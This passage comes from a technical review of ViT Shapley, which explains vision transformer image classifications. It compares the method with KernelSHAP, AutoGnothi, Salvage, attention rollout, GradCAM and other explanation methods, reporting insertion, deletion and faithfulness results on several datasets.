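The KernelSHAP scores come from only 100 images, but the gap in deletion scores is about twice the 0.053 margin on KernelSHAP's score. More accurate Shapley values would evidently make better explanations by these measures.

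Training an explainer saves time only when there are many images to explain. KernelSHAP with paired sampling took between 30 minutes and two hours per image to converge, at about 10,000 evaluations a minute. At that rate it would match the explainer's accuracy in four minutes per image, so it could explain about 285 images in the 19 hours it took to train the explainer on Imagenette. For a few dozen images KernelSHAP is the better choice, and it can run for longer if the user needs more precision.

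Sampling methods have also improved since 2022. Fumagalli and colleagues introduced OddSHAP, which models interactions between features as well as their separate effects, but they tested it on a ViT with images divided into only 16 regions. Computing exact values for 16 regions takes only 65,536 predictions, and the test does not show how many evaluations OddSHAP would need for 196 patches.

### Training on noisy estimates

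In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) replaced the special loss with ordinary regression. For each training image, they computed one estimate of the Shapley values that was inaccurate but took little compute, then trained a network to predict these estimates.

A model can learn accurate values from inaccurate estimates if the estimates average to the true value, because the best prediction under squared error is the average of the labels. Suppose the true value for the dog's head is 0.4, and the estimate is 0.1 half the time and 0.7 the other half. A network that cannot predict which estimate it will get does best by predicting 0.4. The noise adds a constant to the loss without moving its minimum. If every estimate were 0.5, the labels would be more consistent, but the network would learn 0.5 and more training would not correct it. Noise does make each update less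 reliable, so training needs more steps or more images. Since each image has only one label, the averaging has to happen across similar images, and a network that memorised its labels would reproduce their noise.

Experiments on Imagenette support this account. A ViT-Base trained on labels from only 512 KernelSHAP samples was much more accurate than the labels themselves. Across the noise levels tested, the model's error was similar to that of KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples, about ten times as many as the labels used. KernelSHAP has a slight bias that shrinks with more samples. Labels from SGD-Shapley, which has a substantial bias, gave poor results.

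Covert and colleagues also compared training a network with running KernelSHAP on each image when both used the same amount of computation, equivalent to 2,440 KernelSHAP samples per image. Training was more accurate for every dataset size from 250 to 10,000 images, and its advantage grew with the size. When computation is limited, training can therefore be worthwhile for fewer images than the 19-hour run suggests.

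The new method was about as accurate as ViT Shapley's own loss at equal computation. Its advantage is that it works for any quantity with an unbiased estimator, including Banzhaf values and measures of how much each training example is worth. The paper also gives a theoretical argument for the new method: the link between ViT Shapley's loss and the actual error may loosen as the number of features grows. The exact relation derived above makes this less of a concern, because the link does not loosen when the total is fixed, and the conversion factor $2H_{d-1}$ grows only from 11.7 for 196 patches to about 15 for 1,024.

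### A smaller explainer

ViT Shapley trains two full-sized transformers in addition to the classifier. *Gnothi Seauton* (2024) introduces AutoGnothi, which freezes the classifier and attaches two narrow side networks to it, one as the surrogate and one as the explainer. They are trained with the same losses as in ViT Shapley. Each block of a side network takes the output of the matching classifier block, reduced from 768 numbers per token to 96 in the Imagenette version. For ViT-Base on Imagenette, the explainer has 2.42 million trainable parameters instead of 104.72 million and needs 77% less memory during training. Because the explainer reuses the classifier's internal features, one run produces both the prediction and the explanation.

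The same approach works for text, with words or parts of words in place of patches. *Gnothi Seauton* applies it to a BERT language model trained to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The table gives the target-class scores of AutoGnothi and a ViT Shapley explainer retrained for the comparison.

| Model and data | ViT Shapley, insertion | AutoGnothi, insertion | ViT Shapley, deletion | AutoGnothi, deletion |
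|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, Imagenette | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.812 | 0.795 |
| ViT-Base, MURA | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.420 | 0.412 |
| ViT-Base, Pets | 0.942 | 0.938 | 0.496 | 0.489 |
| BERT-Base, Yelp | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.173 | 0.100 |

On images, AutoGnothi and the retrained ViT Shapley are practically tied. But the retrained ViT Shapley is much weaker than the original, which scored 0.691 on deletion for Imagenette and 0.307 for MURA. Part of the difference must come from the classifier and surrogate, because layer-wise relevance propagation, which needs no explainer, also did worse on Imagenette in the new experiments (0.839, against 0.779 originally). Lighter training probably explains much of the rest. Each update used 32 masked images (2 images with 16 sets each) instead of 2,048, and the learning rate was a tenth of the original peak. AutoGnothi therefore matches a full-sized explainer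 under light training, but whether it would match one trained as thoroughly as the original is still unknown.

Two simpler designs did clearly worse on Imagenette. Training only a new output layer on top of the frozen classifier raised the deletion score by 0.141. Training one network to classify and explain at the same time raised it by 0.142 and cut classification accuracy by 4%, because the two tasks often required opposite changes to the shared weights. Joint training of the kind Fan, Yang and Ma propose may have the same problem, although their design differs. AutoGnothi avoids the conflict by leaving the classifier unchanged, but its Shapley values still describe a surrogate, so the doubts about explaining a surrogate instead of the classifier also apply to it.

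## How it compares with attention rollout, GradCAM and other methods

ViT Shapley's estimates are rough, but they could still explain a prediction better than an attention map does. Covert and colleagues compared the method with ten others on ViT-Base classifiers for Imagenette, the MURA bone X-rays and Oxford-IIIT Pets. Two of the ten, rollout and the last layer's attention weights, use attention. Six use gradients or related rules: GradCAM, integrated gradients, Chefer and colleagues' version of LRP, and three variants of the plain input gradient. The other two, leave-one-out and RISE, remove patches.

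### The tests

The true importance of a patch is unknown, so the tests remove patches and record how the prediction changes. Two of these tests are insertion, where a good explanation scores high, and deletion, where it scores low.

Insertion and deletion depend only on the order of the patches. Faithfulness also depends on the size of the scores. It is the correlation, over random sets of removed patches, between the fall in probability and the total score of the removed patches, with every set size given the same weight. Sensitivity-n is the same correlation for sets of one fixed size, n. ROAR ("remove and retrain") deletes the top-ranked patches from every image, retrains the classifier on what is left and measures its accuracy.

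The results below are for each image's true class. They come from 1,000 random Imagenette test images and from MURA X-rays that the classifier had labelled abnormal, which matter more in practice.

| Method | Imagenette insertion | Imagenette deletion | Imagenette faithfulness | MURA insertion | MURA deletion | MURA faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.711 | 0.971 | 0.307 | 0.707 |
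| Rollout | 0.938 | 0.880 | 0.704 | 0.845 | 0.692 | 0.618 |
| GradCAM | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.680 | 0.899 | 0.681 | 0.631 |
| LRP | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.705 | 0.900 | 0.551 | 0.646 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.704 | 0.957 | 0.573 | 0.618 |
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | – | 0.849 | 0.847 | – |

A random order of patches scores 0.951 on Imagenette insertion, because the objects are large and a few patches are often enough to recognise them. Attention rollout and GradCAM do worse than the random order. Because the random score leaves little room for improvement, deletion separates the methods better, and ViT Shapley has a clear lead on deletion for both datasets.

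Some of the weak results depend on the implementation. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scores 0.942 on deletion in the main comparison, barely better than random. That version takes gradients with respect to the patch embeddings. With pixel gradients, it scores 0.779, the same as LRP. GradCAM was designed for convolutional networks, so Covert and colleagues tried two adaptations and reported the one that generally did better. ViT Shapley scores 0.691, much better than any of these alternatives.

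ViT Shapley has no clear lead in a few of the comparisons. On Pets, its insertion score is 0.945 and RISE's is 0.946, although ViT Shapley has a much lower (better) deletion score of 0.388, against 0.466 for LRP and 0.505 for RISE. On Imagenette faithfulness, the confidence intervals of ViT Shapley and several other methods overlap.

The tie on faithfulness probably reflects the metric more than the methods. The version of SmoothGrad that ranks patches almost at random still gets 0.703. If all scores are positive, removing more patches always raises the total score removed and usually lowers the probability, so even a map that gave every patch the same score would show a strong correlation. Sensitivity-n avoids this by fixing the number of patches. ViT Shapley did best overall on that test, especially for small sets, but leave-one-out did best for large ones.

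The ranking on insertion and deletion held for smaller and larger transformers. It also held for a classifier trained on masked images from the start, though ViT Shapley's lead was smaller, with a deletion score of 0.736 compared with 0.793 for RISE.

### Explaining the other classes

A user may also want to know which patches count towards a wrong class, such as "church" for a picture of a dog. Covert and colleagues tested this on Imagenette, leaving out attention rollout because its map is the same for every class. ViT Shapley's insertion score, averaged over the nine wrong classes, was 0.093, compared with 0.023 for RISE, 0.021 for GradCAM and 0.005 for a random ordering of the patches. All the scores are low because a wrong class rarely gets much probability, whichever patches are visible. Most of the other methods did badly because their maps looked much the same for every class.

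The MURA version of this test is closer to a practical use. Covert and colleagues took X-rays classified as normal and looked for the patches that supported "abnormal". Adding patches in ViT Shapley's order gave an average probability of "abnormal" of 0.580, compared with 0.406 for RISE and 0.169 for a random order.

On Imagenette, faithfulness for wrong classes is 0.672 for ViT Shapley and about −0.68 for RISE, LRP and SmoothGrad. This seemingly huge gap is caused by the sign of the scores. When a picture of a dog is fully visible, the model gives "church" a probability near zero. As patches are removed, the prediction moves towards the average over all images, so the probability of "church" rises. Scores that are never negative imply that it should fall, and fall further as more patches are removed. RISE scores are average probabilities, and the SmoothGrad implementation took absolute values,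 so neither can be negative.

This is a limitation of unsigned scores, but ViT Shapley's advantage is smaller than the gap suggests. Reversing the sign of every SmoothGrad score would change its result from −0.683 to 0.683, slightly above ViT Shapley's. The MURA result is better evidence, because the same reversal would give the unsigned methods at most 0.480 there, compared with 0.642 for ViT Shapley.

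### Time per explanation

ViT Shapley took 10.1 milliseconds per Imagenette image on a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, about the same as rollout (10.6). GradCAM took 276 milliseconds, LRP 1.6 seconds and RISE 8.2 seconds.

These times cover all ten classes. GradCAM needs a backward pass for each class, so it takes about 28 milliseconds for one class and nearly a second for the 37 classes in the Pets dataset. ViT Shapley's time hardly changes with the number of classes. Batching also helped ViT Shapley and rollout, which processed 16 images at a time, while GradCAM, LRP and RISE processed one. Batching can't explain most of the difference in time between ViT Shapley and RISE, because RISE makes 2,000 predictions per image. ViT Shapley is the only one of these methods that needs training first.

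### Does the surrogate favour its own explainer?

The surrogate supplied the predictions for both training the explainer and running the insertion, deletion and faithfulness tests. If the surrogate responds oddly to some patches, the explainer can learn those oddities and score higher in the tests as a result. The other methods could not gain this advantage. RISE and leave-one-out also hid parts of the image differently from the tests, blacking out pixels instead of masking attention.

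The original classifier handles missing patches too poorly to serve as the judge instead, but Covert and colleagues also checked the Imagenette results with other models. They deleted the top-ranked patches and measured accuracy in four ways:

| Model that classifies the remaining patches | Result for ViT Shapley when deleting patches |
|---|---|
| The surrogate | Accuracy falls fastest |
| A separate evaluator, trained on masked images | Accuracy falls fastest |
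| A classifier retrained on each method's masked images (ROAR) | Several other methods do better |
| The same, without position information | Accuracy falls fastest when few patches are missing |

The separate evaluator answers the objection most directly because it played no part in training the explainer. ViT Shapley's lead therefore does not depend on the quirks of one surrogate. However, the evaluator was trained on the same kind of masked images as the surrogate, so it could share some of those quirks.

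Covert and colleagues attribute ViT Shapley's weaker result under ROAR to leaked information. If an explanation marks exactly the patches that show a parachute, deleting them leaves a parachute-shaped hole that a retrained classifier can learn to recognise. The explanations were also for the true class, so which patches were deleted depended partly on the label. To test whether leakage was the cause, they retrained without positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each patch's position. ViT Shapley then did best, but only when few patches were missing, so the leak may not fully explain the earlier result.

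ViT Shapley also scored best in all four versions of the test when patches were inserted instead of deleted. The insertion result with retraining is weak evidence, because a recognisable outline raises accuracy, which counts as success on insertion.

A broader objection is that any test based on removing patches favors a method that learns from removing patches. Covert and colleagues acknowledge the connection. The tests still suit a user who wants to know how the prediction would change without certain patches, but they cannot show that this is the right question. In the retrained comparison in *Gnothi Seauton*, ViT Shapley again outperformed rollout, GradCAM, LRP and RISE, but that comparison also used a surrogate to make the predictions.

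The maps can also be evaluated without removing patches, by comparing them with outlines drawn by people. Covert and colleagues chose not to do this because such outlines show what a model should depend on, which may differ from what it does depend on. In their examples, ViT Shapley often highlighted the face of a man holding a tench (a fish) or the sky around a parachute. These patches would count as errors when compared with an outline of the fish or the parachute, even if the classifier relied on them.

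### Salvage and a different loss

In *Salvage*, Naouar, Raum and colleagues (2025) also train an explainer, but they argue that the squared error used to train ViT Shapley suits plain numbers better than probabilities. They also argue that training on random patch sets is inefficient because too many of the sets give similar predictions.

Salvage's explainer gives each patch two numbers per class, $\phi_i^+$ for when the patch is visible and $\phi_i^-$ for when it is hidden. It predicts the classifier's output for a set $s$ as

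$$u(s)=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{i\in s}\phi_i^+ +\sum_{i\notin s}\phi_i^-\Big),$$

and training reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, between this prediction and the real one. The patch's score is $\phi_i^+-\phi_i^-$. Salvage also uses the current scores to choose the training sets. Half of the sets tend to show the patches that seem important, and the other half tend to hide them.

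The sum inside the softmax equals a constant plus the scores of the visible patches. Salvage therefore models patch effects as additive on a logarithmic scale. A rise from 0.90 to 0.99 is large on that scale because it multiplies the odds by 11, but it is only 0.09 on ViT Shapley's scale. Naouar and colleagues call the results Shapley values, but the theorem behind ViT Shapley applies to squared error with one particular weighting of the sets, and Salvage changes both. Its scores may rank patches better without being better estimates of the Shapley values targeted by ViT Shapley.

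Naouar and colleagues tested the methods on Imagenette, Pets, MURA and WBC, a set of white blood cell images. Their main measure is the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), the insertion score minus the deletion score, given here in percentage points. An earlier study found that when the way of hiding patches changes, method rankings stay more consistent under SRG than under insertion or deletion alone.

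| SRG (higher is better) | Imagenette | Pets | MURA | WBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvage | 51.3 | 68.5 | 68.6 | 69.7 |
| ViT Shapley | 40.3 | 61.1 | 65.3 | 57.4 |
| RISE | 22.9 | 63.7 | 56.5 | 20.7 |
| Rollout | 32.0 | 52.0 | 17.6 | 48.1 |
| LRP | 27.9 | 49.5 | 19.3 | 37.0 |
| GradCAM | −1.9 | 10.6 | 16.2 | −18.5 |

On Imagenette, Salvage beats ViT Shapley only on deletion, scoring 47.1 against 58.4 (lower is better), while ViT Shapley is slightly ahead on insertion. Both methods find enough patches to identify the object, but Salvage finds more of the redundant patches that can sustain the prediction when others are removed. On Pets, RISE beats ViT Shapley because of its insertion score, which is consistent with the tie in the original experiment.

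Naouar and colleagues tested each of the two changes alone. The new loss did better than squared error on Imagenette, Pets and WBC but slightly worse on MURA. The guided choice of sets clearly helped on Imagenette and MURA and made little difference on Pets and WBC. The comparison may understate ViT Shapley's performance on Imagenette, where its explainer trained for 50 passes through the data instead of the original 100.

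Rollout does much better here than in the original experiment. In the 2022 results on Imagenette, insertion minus deletion was 5.8 points for rollout and 29.4 for ViT Shapley, a gap of 23.6 points. Here the gap is 8.3. Naouar and colleagues used a classifier that was pretrained with a different method, DINOv2, and had registers. Registers are extra tokens that keep the transformer from storing general information in background patches, which would distort attention maps. How far rollout falls behind therefore depends on the classifier, though on MURA it is still 48 points behind.

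Naouar and colleagues also measured how much of each map's positive score lay inside the human-drawn animal outlines that come with Pets. The share was 52.7% for ViT Shapley, 64.9% for Salvage, 63.9% for LRP and 51.5% for rollout. RISE had only 30.1%, the same as a random map, even though it beat ViT Shapley on SRG. RISE gives every patch a positive score, so much of its total falls on the background even when it ranks the patches well.

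Another of their tests is less informative. They added up each explainer's scores for every class and took the class with the highest total as its prediction. These predictions were correct for 98.9% of Imagenette images with Salvage and 0.05% with ViT Shapley, which is far below chance. ViT Shapley probably did badly because its last step corrects the totals using the surrogate's predictions. Its training therefore doesn't constrain the totals before that correction, and they don't show whether the differences between patches are right.

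### Results with 1,000 classes

The original experiments used datasets with at most 37 classes. In *ViT-CX*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) pointed out that ViT Shapley's performance on large datasets such as ImageNet was hard to assess because training the explainer takes so much computation. They added that the explainer is also a black box that might need explaining.

Fan and colleagues later included ViT Shapley in a comparison on the full ImageNet, with 1,000 classes. Their own model is a classifier that computes a score for each patch and class and adds the patch scores to make its prediction. During training it processes each image twice, once whole and once with only the patches in a random set $s$, and the Shapley part of the loss is

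$$\Big(\sum_{i\in s}\phi_i(x_s)-\sum_{i\in s}\phi_i(x)\Big)^2.$$

The loss is zero if a patch's score stays the same when other patches disappear. ViT Shapley can reduce its loss only by explaining a fixed surrogate better, while this network can also make its predictions easier to explain by changing how it classifies. Its ViT-Base version reached 76.8% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for the standard classifier, so the conflict between classifying and explaining that appeared in *Gnothi Seauton*'s joint training isn't inevitable.

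The table gives three of their measures. AOPC is the average drop in the model's confidence when the highest-scoring pixels are perturbed. SaCo divides the pixels into ten groups by score and checks whether higher-scoring groups affect the prediction more. Overlap compares the map with a human outline of the object. TokenTM is a 2024 method that combines attention with a measure of how each layer changes the tokens.

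| ImageNet, ViT-Base | AOPC | SaCo | Overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.547 | 0.119 | 45.1 |
| Rollout | 0.671 | 0.289 | 39.3 |
| ViT Shapley | 0.676 | 0.410 | 58.2 |
| LRP | 0.715 | 0.441 | 61.0 |
| TokenTM | 0.755 | 0.483 | 64.8 |
| Fan and colleagues' own model | 0.803 | 0.520 | 66.4 |

The last row describes a different classifier, so its lead reflects both a better explanation and a model that is easier to explain. The methods in the other rows all explain the same ViT-Base. Among them, ViT Shapley scores worse than LRP, although it beat LRP on every dataset in the original paper and in *Salvage*. ViT Shapley is level with rollout on AOPC but clearly better on SaCo and overlap.

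The number of classes may be one reason. An explainer for ImageNet has to produce 196,000 scores per image instead of 1,960, and nearly all of them are for classes whose probability is close to zero. In the original results, ViT Shapley's lead over LRP, measured as insertion minus deletion, was 0.315 with two classes, 0.106 with ten and 0.133 with 37. The lead did not shrink steadily as the number of classes grew, but this is only a limited check because 37 classes is far fewer than ImageNet's 1,000.

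Training may matter more, because ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, 135 times as many as Imagenette. At the original speed, 100 passes through them would take more than 100 days on the same two graphics cards. Fan and colleagues may have used much faster hardware or much less training, but they don't describe how they trained the ViT Shapley explainer in the main text of their paper.

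It also doesn't say how they perturbed the pixels, which can change the ranking. Xie and colleagues blacked out the goldfish in a photograph, and a vision transformer still gave "goldfish" a probability of 0.973, apparently because it recognised the shape of the hole. When they added noise to the hidden area, the probability fell to 0.005. A test that blacks out pixels could therefore penalise a method for tracing the object accurately. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared nine ways of replacing pixels, using 6,000 explanations of a pretrained vision transformer, and found that deletion rankings depended too much on the replacement to be reliable. Insertion rankings were somewhat more stable.

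Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, left ViT Shapley out of their ImageNet comparison, saying that its explainer could not scale to 1,000 classes. They also cited its score of "only 0.294" on Imagenette, where their own method, BiCAM, gets 0.382 on ImageNet. The 0.294 matches the insertion score minus the deletion score in the original ViT Shapley paper, but it isn't comparable with BiCAM's score because the two experiments used different datasets, classifiers and methods of removing patches. By the same calculation, rollout scored 0.058 in the original Imagenette experiment and 0.269 in Su and Luo's ImageNet test, which blacked out patches. These changes in the experiment raised rollout's score by 0.211, more than the 0.088 gap between ViT Shapley and BiCAM.
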